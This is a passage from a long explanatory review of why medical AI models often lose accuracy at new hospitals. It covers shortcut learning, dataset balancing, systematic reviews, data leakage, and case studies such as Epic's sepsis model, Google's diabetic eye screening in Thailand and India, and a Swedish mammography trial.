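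With a threshold of 50%, the network flags the Stanford patient and clears the Spanish one. A network trained only at Stanford would have flagged both, so adding the Spanish data makes the network miss more sick patients in Spain. The two estimates are accurate on average as long as each hospital's disease rate stays the same. Neither estimate is justified at a third hospital, because the network has no reliable way to determine which of the two hospitals the third resembles.

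In 37 of the 47 cases where performance fell, accuracy rose for the patients whom this shortcut labels correctly and fell for the others. Performance tended to fall further when the added hospital had a lower disease rate. Pneumonia models mostly got worse, while models for detecting an enlarged heart, which is easier to see, nearly always improved.

The accuracy that Compton and colleagues report depends on the threshold, but AUC does not. This may explain why their result seems to contradict that of Zech and colleagues, whose network trained on two hospitals had the highest AUC at a third. Compton and colleagues' median accuracy for pneumonia in the worst-served group was only 16%, so the threshold probably suited few of those patients. In the example above, a lower threshold for Spain would catch the patient with the faint shadow, so separate thresholds might undo part of the harm.

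Compton and colleagues instead tried balancing the data by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the disease rates matched. In the example, this would keep all 599 Spanish patients with fluid but only 888 of the 9,401 without it. Balancing improved on plain pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a second hospital had hurt, and in 33 of them it also beat training on one hospital. But it worsened results in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, probably because it discarded so many patients.

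### Searching for features that stay the same

Another family of methods, called domain generalisation, keeps all the patients but changes the training to try to make the network use only features that relate to the disease in the same way at every hospital. One well-known method, invariant risk minimisation, favours features for which the same final classifier works best at every training hospital. The assumption is that real signs of disease mean the same thing everywhere and shortcuts do not.

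Related methods brought no clear improvement in two comparisons described earlier, on the Camelyon17 tissue slides and on Luu and Tuchinov's brain scans.

Some methods discourage a network from using features whose link to disease varies between hospitals. But medical datasets rarely include many hospitals, and with only a few, irrelevant features can look stable by chance. Suppose a dataset has 100 irrelevant features, each equally likely to be more common in sick or in healthy patients at any given hospital. With three hospitals, about 25 of them will be more common in the same group at every hospital and look like stable signs of disease, while with ten hospitals, most likely none will. The methods can also discourage the network from using a real sign of disease, which may be common at only one hospital if that hospital sees early pneumonia and another sees late pneumonia. Finally, the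 best setting for how strongly to enforce stability depends on the new hospital, whose patient data the team does not have.

The methods work better when the team can identify the shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several of them on such shortcuts. Feature disentanglement splits the network's features into one part that predicts the disease and another that predicts the shortcut, and it penalizes any statistical dependence between them.

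For chest X-rays, the disease was fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex, which matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. For cross-sectional scans of the retina, the disease was drusen (small deposits under the retina) and the shortcut was an artificial image filter. The table gives AUCs on test images where the link between shortcut and disease was absent and where it was reversed.

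| Training | X-ray, no link | X-ray, reversed | Retina, no link | Retina, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing only | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Hiding the shortcut | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Disentanglement (distance correlation) | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| The same, with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Disentanglement (mutual information) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

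Distance correlation and mutual information are two ways to measure dependence. Rebalancing here means showing the network rare combinations more often, such as women with fluid if most of the sick patients are men. On X-rays, where the shortcut was natural, rebalancing did as well as the best disentanglement methods. On the retinal scans, adding disentanglement raised the AUC on reversed images from 0.90 to 0.98 and made it vary much less between runs. The mutual-information method did well without rebalancing but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with two or three for the other leading methods.

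After rebalancing alone, a classifier could still identify the patient's sex from the disease features 67% of the time. Adding distance correlation reduced this to 54% but left the X-ray AUCs almost unchanged. As with hospital signatures, a network's features can contain information that barely affects its diagnosis.

All the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the benchmark does not show how well the networks would work at a new hospital. The methods also need every training image to be labeled for the shortcut. Müller and Berens acknowledge that a network may turn to another shortcut once training blocks the known one. The methods generally helped less when the link in the training data was weaker.

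### Whether a model needs to work everywhere

Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, dispute the assumption behind this work that a good model should work at other hospitals. They imagine a model that predicts a contagious bowel infection at hospital A and helps staff there prevent outbreaks. The model fails at hospital B, which lacks hospital A's policy of restricting antibiotics. They see no reason for hospital A to stop using it.

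Futoma and colleagues' argument is strongest for models that predict the results of care. Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment, so a model that predicts death is partly predicting what local doctors and families will decide. Removing all local information from such a model would make it much less accurate. Futoma and colleagues accept that broad validity is more realistic for some imaging tasks, such as detecting diabetic eye disease, and that it is necessary for research into the biology of a disease. They also want developers to know why a model works, because hospital A will need to update its model if the hospital drops its antibiotic policy.

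In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose a procedure for testing and adapting a model at each hospital. The hospital first tests the model on its own past patients. It then runs the model in silent mode, recording predictions without showing them to doctors, and compares them with patients' actual outcomes. It can fine-tune the model on the data collected in this period. After launch, it repeats the test at regular intervals. The researchers argue that passing a test at a few outside hospitals proves little about how a model will perform at the next one. They would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

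The disagreement is partly about wording. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) calls external validation necessary, but uses the term to mean testing on new data from the population the model is meant to serve. A hospital that tests a model on its own patients before using it satisfies both sides. The NHS and Vietnamese results also support local testing, since the same network needed different thresholds at different NHS hospitals and was almost useless in Vietnam.

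*Generalization in medical AI* (2023) recommends repeated local validation where a hospital has local data and labels, but in practice many hospitals have little data and few labels. Suppose a hospital sees 60 patients with a collapsed lung a year and checks its model every three months. Each check includes about 15 of them. If the model finds 12 of the 15, the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 55% to 93%, so the check could not distinguish a model that still finds 90% of cases from one that now finds 60%. Someone also has to establish the true diagnosis for every patient in the test.

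Staff and money are also scarce in poorer countries. Yang and colleagues list power cuts, unreliable internet connections and a shortage of AI specialists among the obstacles, and warn that spending on AI could take money from more basic needs. They suggest an offline program into which a doctor types the 14 measurements. A small hospital could then use a model, but would still lack the patients needed to check it.

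Hospitals with similar patients could pool their test results, much as the brain tumour competition sent models to many institutions and collected only the scores. This would narrow the confidence intervals and include more patients from rare groups, whom a single hospital might see once or twice a year. But a pooled average can look good while the model fails at one of the contributing hospitals, which is the problem Futoma and colleagues started from.

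## Reviews of the published studies

Most of the experiments so far come from researchers who set out to test reliability. Systematic reviews show what developers do in general, because reviewers search databases by fixed rules and record what every matching paper reports. A meta-analysis also pools the results into an average, usually giving more weight to more precise studies.

Piffer and colleagues reviewed 77 studies, published up to July 2022, whose authors described their image datasets as small. Of these studies, 75% used transfer learning, 69% used basic augmentation and 14% used generative adversarial networks. Only four explicitly reported external validation, yet 53 suggested that their model could be used clinically. The datasets ranged from 16 to 299,000 samples, and the largest were small only relative to the network.

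The average AUC was 0.90, but nearly all the results came from internal tests, so this average doesn't indicate whether the remedies kept the models accurate elsewhere. Piffer and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in AUC between studies with and without augmentation, but those studies also differed in disease, type of scan and network, any of which could explain the gap.

### How often developers test elsewhere

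Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019, before the pandemic. The median study had 460 patients, and 44% of the studies took all their data from one hospital. Only 5% mentioned calculating how many patients they needed.

Four reviews from 2026 each cover one kind of cancer. The largest, *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues), includes 213 studies. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy of radiomics, deep learning, and hybrid AI for invasiveness* (Dong, Li and colleagues) covers models that use CT scans to classify whether a hazy lung nodule is an invasive cancer. *Deep learning for detecting early gastric cancer with white-light endoscopy* (Liu, Li and colleagues) covers models that find early stomach cancer in ordinary endoscopy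 images. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (Bravo-Gonzalez, Dominguez-Ruiz and colleagues) covers a cancer inside the eye, the rarest of the four diseases.

| Review | Subject | Studies | Externally validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piffer and colleagues | Small image datasets | 77 | 4 (5%) |
| Kelly and colleagues | Radiology, 2015–2019 | 535 | 169 (32%) |
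| Brak and colleagues | Brain tumours on MRI | 213 | 40 (19%) |
| Dong and colleagues | Lung nodules on CT | 22 | 9 (41%) |
| Liu and colleagues | Early stomach cancer | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Bravo-Gonzalez and colleagues | Diagnosis of uveal melanoma | 13 | 3 (23%) |

The fields and the definitions of external validation differ too much for these rates to show a trend, but the rates do show that researchers still test some models only on internal data. Of the brain tumour studies, more than half appeared in 2025 or early 2026, and fewer than one in five overall had an external test.

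The test sets are also small. In the lung nodule studies, the median test set had about 90 nodules. If half of those were invasive and a model found 40 of the 45, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 77% to 95%. A team with a test set of that size could easily miss a ten-point drop in sensitivity at another hospital.

### How much performance falls

Kelly and colleagues could directly compare internal and external results in 77 of the radiology studies. External performance was 6% lower on average, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The drop was 10% or less in 60 studies and larger in the other 17, more than a fifth of the total. The average mixes different measures, such as Dice scores, AUCs and accuracy. For an AUC of 0.90, a relative fall of 6% gives about 0.85, and a fall of 44% gives about 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

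The losses look larger for stomach cancer. Pooled sensitivity fell from 0.91 in 15 internal tests to 0.82 in four external ones, and specificity fell from 0.93 to 0.83. In the internal tests, an average of 36% of the images showed cancer. At that rate, a positive result would be right 88% of the time with the internal figures and 73% with the external ones.

However, those two sets of results come from different groups of models, so the gap can't be attributed only to moving to another hospital. When Liu and colleagues left out the studies with a high risk of bias, internal sensitivity fell to 0.86, which closes more than half the gap. The confidence interval for external sensitivity, 0.61 to 0.93, also includes the original internal figure. Some loss of sensitivity is likely, but four studies are too few to establish how large it is.

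An average fall of 6% is small compared with the losses in many of the experiments described earlier, such as the mammography comparison and Rafferty and Rajan's tests on chest X-rays. Those researchers reported every pairing of training and test data, whereas a developer chooses which outside hospital to use for testing and whether to publish the result.

### An eye cancer where models held up

In all three externally validated studies of uveal melanoma, the model did about as well on outside patients as on its own, or better.

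| Task | Method | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a mole in the eye will become melanoma | Decision trees | 0.864 | 0.931 |
| Tell small melanomas from moles in photographs | Network to outline the growth, then decision trees | 0.885 | 0.880 |
| Tell small melanomas from moles using a doctor's findings | Logistic regression | 0.849 | 0.861 |

The AUCs do not show some problems. The photograph model was tested on only 53 external images, and its sensitivity fell from 100% to 80% while its specificity rose from 74% to 81%. This shift suggests that the threshold did not suit the new patients, though with so few images it could be due to chance. The regression model's risk estimates were poorly calibrated at the second hospital. Bravo-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the model that predicts which moles will become melanoma may have had a higher external AUC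 because the rates of transformation differed between the two groups of patients.

Still, all three models worked on outside patients, and one of them was developed on just 123 people. None of the three made its final prediction with a deep network. The regression used a handful of signs that eye doctors already look for, such as fluid under the retina and the height of the growth, and the photograph model used measurements such as area, brightness and shape. A model limited to such inputs has fewer ways to overfit or to rely on features that identify the hospital, which may be why these three worked elsewhere. Three studies are too few to confirm this, and most of the ten models without an external test were deep networks, so nobody knows whether they would have done worse.

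### Common faults in COVID-19 models

The COVID-19 pandemic produced hundreds of imaging models within months, making it a useful case study of what goes wrong when researchers work quickly with whatever data they can find. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for papers and preprints from January to early October 2020. Of the 2,212 they found, 415 seemed relevant from their titles and abstracts. The reviewers then discarded papers that did not describe their methods well enough, which removed 215 of the 254 deep-learning papers, most often for not explaining how the final model was chosen.

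The final version of the review, summarised in AuntMinnie's *Frankenstein datasets, other flaws hamper COVID-19 AI studies*, covers the 62 papers that remained. The reviewers judged none of the models fit for clinical use. The discarded papers were less well documented, so their models were probably no better.

Small and skewed datasets both contributed to the models' unreliability. Among the 32 diagnostic studies with clear figures, 19 used fewer than 2,000 images or patients to develop the model. The choice of patients carried a high risk of bias in 45 papers. Sixteen papers took their comparison images from a public collection of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five, and most of these papers did not mention that the patients were children. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a network could do well by telling adults from children. Most public collections also accepted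 images from anyone, without proof that the patient had COVID-19.

Only 13 papers reported an external test, and one of those tests was not external. The researchers had trained on two public datasets and tested on a third, without realising that the third contained the other two. The University of Cambridge (2021), where much of the review team worked, called such collections "Frankenstein datasets" because they had merged and changed over time until nobody could trace their images.

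Roberts and colleagues assessed the models' methods but did not run the models on new patients, so the review does not show how many would have failed. It also covers nine unusual months, when few hospitals had many cases to share, so fault rates may be lower in fields that had more time.

### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when information about the test patients reaches the model during training, as when the test dataset contains the training images. A less obvious form can arise when developers cut three-dimensional scans into flat slices, which Piffer and colleagues describe as an increasingly popular way to get thousands of training images from a few dozen patients.

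Suppose a team has CT scans of 40 people, half of them with a disease, and cuts each scan into 50 slices. It then randomly assigns 80% of the 2,000 slices to training and the rest to testing. A typical test slice has a 96% chance of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training set. Neighbouring slices look almost the same, so a program could be right nearly every time by copying the label of the most similar training image, without learning to recognise the disease, but it would be right only about half the time on a new patient.

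As with augmented copies, the remedy is to split the data by patient first. The team would then test on 400 slices from eight people it had not trained on. The confidence interval would still have to account for there being only eight patients, because one calculated for 400 independent images would be far too narrow.

Reviewers often can't tell whether data leaked between a study's training and test sets. Only five of the 13 diagnostic studies of uveal melanoma reported keeping all of each patient's images in the same set. Dong and colleagues did not check systematically whether slices of the same nodule appeared in both the training and test sets, so some of the high scores they pooled may be inflated.

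### Which results reach the reviews

Publication bias arises when good results are more likely to be published than bad ones. Kelly and colleagues suspect it in radiology because so many studies reported high performance and only small drops in performance on external data. If they are right, a pooled average would be too high even if every published study were sound.

Reviewers look for publication bias with a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely but evenly around the average. If the small studies with poor results are missing, the plot is lopsided. The trim-and-fill method estimates how many studies are missing, adds artificial ones to balance the plot and recalculates the average. For lung nodules, it added four studies, which lowered the pooled sensitivity from 0.88 to 0.85 and the AUC from 0.92 to 0.91. On this evidence,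 publication bias exaggerates the results only slightly, but the adjustment relies on assumptions about what the missing studies would have found.

A lopsided plot can have causes other than publication bias. In the brain tumour review, the less precise studies tended to report lower Dice scores, the opposite of what we would expect if small studies with poor results had gone unpublished. A simpler explanation is that a Dice score cannot exceed 1, so scores near the top vary less and look more precise. Brak and colleagues conclude that they can neither confirm nor rule out publication bias. The stomach cancer review found a lopsided plot for external tests, but the plot had only four studies, and ten is a common minimum for testing whether a plot is lopsided.

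Selection also affects which teams test their models externally. Brain tumour studies with external validation had an average Dice score of 0.905, compared with 0.887 for the others. The difference could be due to chance, or, as Brak and colleagues suggest, teams with strong models may be more willing to test them elsewhere. Because the two groups of studies used different models, the comparison doesn't show how a model's performance changes at a new hospital. The lung nodule review has the same weakness, because its similar AUCs for studies with external validation (0.91) and without (0.92) also come from different models.

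A review's inclusion criteria can introduce further selection. Santos and Amorim-Lopes (2025), in *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, looked for cancer models with both an external test and evidence of clinical usefulness, and accepted only papers from highly ranked journals. They read 636 papers in full and kept 56. Clinicians generally did better with the AI's help, but these results come from some of the field's most thorough work. Even in these studies, the reviewers found small samples and little testing across countries and ethnic groups.

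### External tests that share a source

Many tests that count as external are easier than using the model at an unrelated hospital. Most of the 40 externally validated brain tumour studies used a second public benchmark for the test. Some trained models on the 2020 edition of BraTS, an annual tumour-outlining competition, and tested them on the 2021 edition. The competition prepares and labels its scans in a standard way, which removes many of the differences a model would meet in practice. Few studies tested models on clinical patients from several independent hospitals.

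All 22 lung nodule studies, and all the patients in their external test sets, came from East Asia. Some of these sets consisted of later patients from the same source. Testing on such patients can reveal changes over time, but it usually involves the same scanners, doctors and referral habits. In Western screening programmes, these nodules occur more often in older smokers, whereas many patients in the reviewed studies were women who had never smoked. No study tested a model on patients like those in the West.

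### What a pooled average hides

A confidence interval around a pooled average shows how precisely reviewers know the average. To estimate what a new hospital should expect, reviewers calculate a prediction interval, which also accounts for the variation between studies. In the brain tumour review, the pooled Dice score was 0.871, with a confidence interval of 0.852 to 0.889 and a prediction interval of 0.788 to 0.953. Brak and colleagues describe the latter range as the difference between clinically useful and unusable outlines.

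Liu and colleagues give no prediction interval for their external tests, but a rough calculation from their estimate of the variation between studies suggests that the sensitivity in a new test could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.98. The pooled sensitivity of 0.82 is therefore little help to a hospital deciding whether to trust one of these models.

Prediction intervals still use one result per study. If a study tests a model at five hospitals but publishes only the combined score, reviewers cannot see that the model failed at one of them. The brain tumour competition described earlier avoided this problem by reporting results for each institution.

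### Small datasets or skewed ones

Reviews cover hundreds of datasets, but so far they can't show whether small size or skewed data does more harm.

Piffer and colleagues found that studies with more data did not report better performance. In the brain tumour review, sample size, year of publication, number of MRI types and use of explanation methods together accounted for only 5% of the variation in Dice scores. These results don't show that the number of patients is unimportant, because each study measures performance on its own test set, and larger datasets often contain more varied and difficult patients. A model trained on 300 patients at one clinic might score 0.92 there, while a model trained on 3,000 patients from ten hospitals scores 0.88 on its more varied test set. A review comparing these scores would associate the larger dataset with worse performance, even if the model trained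 on it did better at every hospital that tested both.

The lung nodule review did find that studies with fewer than 150 test nodules had lower sensitivity (0.71 vs. 0.87) and higher specificity (0.92 vs. 0.80) than larger ones. But this compares the sizes of test sets, not training sets, and the pattern could come from a different choice of threshold. The review also cannot be used to estimate the effect of geographical skew, because every study had the same skew.

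In the stomach cancer review, the size of the training dataset was significantly related to the results. However, the review compared two studies that used large public datasets with 13 that used small hospital datasets, so either the size or the source of the data could explain the difference in results.

To separate the two effects, a study has to change one factor and hold the other constant, as Compton and colleagues and Zech and colleagues did in the chest X-ray experiments described earlier. A review could approximate this comparison if papers routinely reported how many patients and hospitals supplied the training data and gave a separate result for each outside hospital. Many papers omit even simpler figures. Of the 61 brain tumour studies that reported a Dice score, only 15 gave both the spread of the scores and the sample size, which reviewers need to pool the results.

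## Evidence from systems in clinical use

Most of the models in those reviews never reached a clinic. The ones that did reach a clinic passed a further check by a regulator or the hospital that installed them, so they may be more reliable.

In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) tried to find every published study of medical AI models with regulatory approval or in active clinical use. They used software to screen the abstracts of 296,499 papers on AI, which identified 510 such studies. They excluded 339 that gave too little information about the patients or the results. The remaining 171 covered 209,772 patients.

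Of the 164 patient groups with a known location, 47 were from China and 31 from the United States. Eight were from lower-middle-income countries and none from low-income countries.

### AI and clinicians, at home and elsewhere

The studies compared AI with clinicians on the same cases. The table gives the average share of cases each got right. The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large if AI and clinicians were equally accurate.

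| Patients | AI | Clinicians | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 81.7% | 77.8% | < .001 |
| Same country or city as the model's development | 82.9% | 77.3% | < .001 |
| Different country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | .45 |
| White and Asian | 82.0% | 78.1% | < .001 |
| Black and multiracial | 79.7% | 79.2% | .93 |
| High- and upper-middle-income countries | 81.6% | 77.5% | < .001 |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | .48 |

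AI did better than clinicians where it was developed, but not elsewhere. Chen, Li and Lin describe AI's results in the under-represented groups as "not significantly different" from those of clinicians. They suggest that a model as good as a competent doctor would still be valuable where specialists are scarce.

A P value of .45 does not show that AI and clinicians performed equally well. A range calculated from that P value suggests that, outside the setting where the model was developed, the true gap could plausibly be anything from 8 points in clinicians' favour to 4 points in AI's. In lower-middle-income countries, AI could plausibly be anything from more than 20 points worse than clinicians to about 10 points better. To show that AI is good enough, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a shortfall they could accept, then show that the true shortfall is smaller. Neither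 result would meet a 5-point limit.

However, the difference between home and elsewhere is probably real. AI was 5.6 points ahead of clinicians at home and 2.2 points behind elsewhere, a change of 7.8 points with a margin of error of roughly 7 points, judging from the P values. The clinicians' accuracy was almost the same in both settings, which suggests the cases elsewhere were not much harder. But the two sets of studies involved different models and diseases, so the comparison does not show how any one model's performance changes when it is used in a new place.

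It also uses location as a proxy for training data. A model trained on one hospital's patients and tested at another hospital in the same city would count as in-distribution. An American company's model would count as out-of-distribution in India even if it was trained partly on Indian patients.

The results by race are weaker still. When a paper did not report race, the researchers inferred it from the patients' country. Some of the comparisons between races are therefore really comparisons between countries. For Black and multiracial patients, the data are compatible with AI being about 11 points better or worse than clinicians.

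Chen, Li and Lin warn that AI may match clinicians in poor countries only because overworked doctors there set a low standard. Their figures don't support this, since clinicians in lower-middle-income countries had the highest accuracy in the table, but eight groups of patients are too few to rule it out. The search covered 1998 to January 2024, so the averages describe older products and largely exclude those based on language models.

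### A sepsis model trained on 405,000 hospital visits

The best-documented failure among products in clinical use is a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, released it in 2018. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters. The model was a form of logistic regression, so by the sample-size formula described earlier, it had more than enough data.

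Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). At the threshold they used, it raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

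Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. That would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases and its AUC would have stayed the same.

A difference in how sepsis was defined explains the gap better. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by flagging patients whom doctors were already treating, for whom an alert has little value. An X-ray model can similarly score well by detecting chest drains. In Michigan, the sepsis model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly,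 7% of all those with the condition.

This case shows that a large training set does not guarantee good results at a new hospital. It is less clear how much of the loss in performance came from differences between patients, because the definition of sepsis changed at the same time.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of differences between hospitals. One of the pooled studies ran the model at nine hospitals in a single network and found AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest came from the hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of patients. According to Patel and colleagues, Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals, so even hundreds of thousands of encounters can be a narrow sample.

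Results for Epic's other models are more mixed. The table compares the AUCs that Epic reported with the pooled results from outside tests. The last column shows the number of hospitals, or the number of separate patient groups where a study tested more than one.

| Model predicts | Epic's AUC | Outside AUC | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (death or unplanned intensive care) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 15 |
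| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 11 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 7 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

The deterioration model kept its accuracy on average, though individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. It may have kept its accuracy better than the sepsis model partly because hospitals can record death and admission to intensive care in much the same way, but may define sepsis differently. The fall for end-of-life care is probably smaller than it looks. Two of the three tests included only cancer patients, whose risks are harder to tell apart than those of a mixed population. The third included adults over 65 in general and gave an AUC of 0.82.

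### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022 that combines decision trees and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Each hospital can fine-tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first. For each health system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

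| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old model's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the improvement was smaller than a comparison with the 2021 figure of 0.63 would suggest. Because every site fine-tuned the model, the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from local data, the new definition, or the more flexible method.

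The thresholds differed widely even after fine-tuning. A hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. The model also performed worse at the two large referral hospitals, where patients were more complex and more of them developed sepsis after admission. Wong and colleagues found no sign that it was disproportionately worse for any age group, sex, race or ethnicity.

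The results look better than what a nurse on the ward would see, for two reasons. First, Epic advises hospitals to ignore the score in the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. In Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Second, the results count patients rather than individual scores. When the researchers counted scores, they found one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours for every 21 to 35 scores above the threshold. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

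By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs ran into a different problem in Thailand. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) that the country had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses sent photographs to a specialist and could wait up to ten weeks for an answer. The AI could in principle give one within ten minutes, and its accuracy was above 90% in earlier tests.

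For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used a Google system to check eye photographs for diabetic eye disease. Google had designed the system to reject poor-quality photographs, because a blurred or dark area might hide signs of disease. The nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and a nurse at one clinic said the staff had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

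This is a distribution shift in the photographs and the clinics' working conditions. An accuracy figure based only on usable photographs would not have revealed it, because the system gave no diagnosis for the others.

The team addressed the problem without building a new model. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that they changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's records before the patient had to travel.

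The system did well on diagnosis itself. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening disease, the AI's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retinal specialists who checked the same images. Specificity was about 95% for both. The model's main training data came from outside Thailand, so this is one of the clearest successes for a model used in a new country.

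### The same system in India

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a system trained on more than 130,000 images from EyePACS, an American screening collection, and three Indian hospital datasets. By then the system had screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. The researchers checked its results for a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites, which used three makes of camera. Sensitivity for the most severe disease was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. The system rated the few severe cases it missed as moderate, so it still referred all of these patients to a specialist.

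Some of the training images came from India, so the study did not test the system on an entirely new population. The sample also included only images on which three expert graders reached agreement, which probably removed some difficult cases. Most of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily.

Image quality remained a problem. The system rejected 20.9% of the photographs, about the same share as in the Thai clinics, while the experts considered only 13.1% unusable. It rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. A system can therefore be accurate on the images it accepts and still serve older patients less well, because they more often get no result.

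A test of another product suggests that the type of camera can greatly affect accuracy. The Singapore Eye Research Institute developed an eye-screening model using hospital photographs that experts took with table-top cameras after dilating the patients' pupils with drops. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested it on 11,199 people in India, whom field workers photographed at home with a handheld camera and no drops. The model recognised only 63% of the eyes that needed a specialist, and 70% of its positive results were wrong. The patients and the model also differed from those in Google's study, so the camera may not explain the whole difference in results.

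### A Swedish trial of breast screening

Unlike these studies, a large Swedish trial randomly assigned patients to care with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women who attended breast screening in 2021 and 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas for them. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the system as ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara, version 1.7.0.

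| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one. The trial mainly aimed to show that AI would not increase them by more than 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met that goal but did not show a reduction. The researchers had set the 20% limit beforehand, whereas the comparison of AI with clinicians in poorer countries had no such test.

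Based on these rates, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The higher sensitivity therefore came mostly from finding extra cancers that would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Earlier detection may help some women, but the trial has not yet shown that it saves lives. The gain in sensitivity was similar across ages and breast densities and came from invasive cancers.

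The trial is strong evidence that this way of using AI works in Swedish screening, but weaker evidence that it would work in other countries. The women all attended one country's screening programme, and Gommers and colleagues broke sensitivity down by age, breast density and type of cancer but not by ethnicity. The trial also measured how radiologists and AI performed together. A programme with less experienced radiologists might catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, and one where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram would have a different baseline for comparison.

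The share of recalled women who have cancer also depends on how common the disease is. At the Swedish rates, about 30% of the women whom radiologists recalled with AI's help would have cancer. If cancer were half as common and nothing else changed, the figure would be about 18%.

The trial compared two ways of reading mammograms, not two sets of training data, so it also does not show that Transpara overcame narrow training data. A good result could mean that the AI learned features that work everywhere or that Swedish women resemble those it trained on. Testing the same version in a population very different from the one it trained on would help show which explanation is right.

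### What regulators ask

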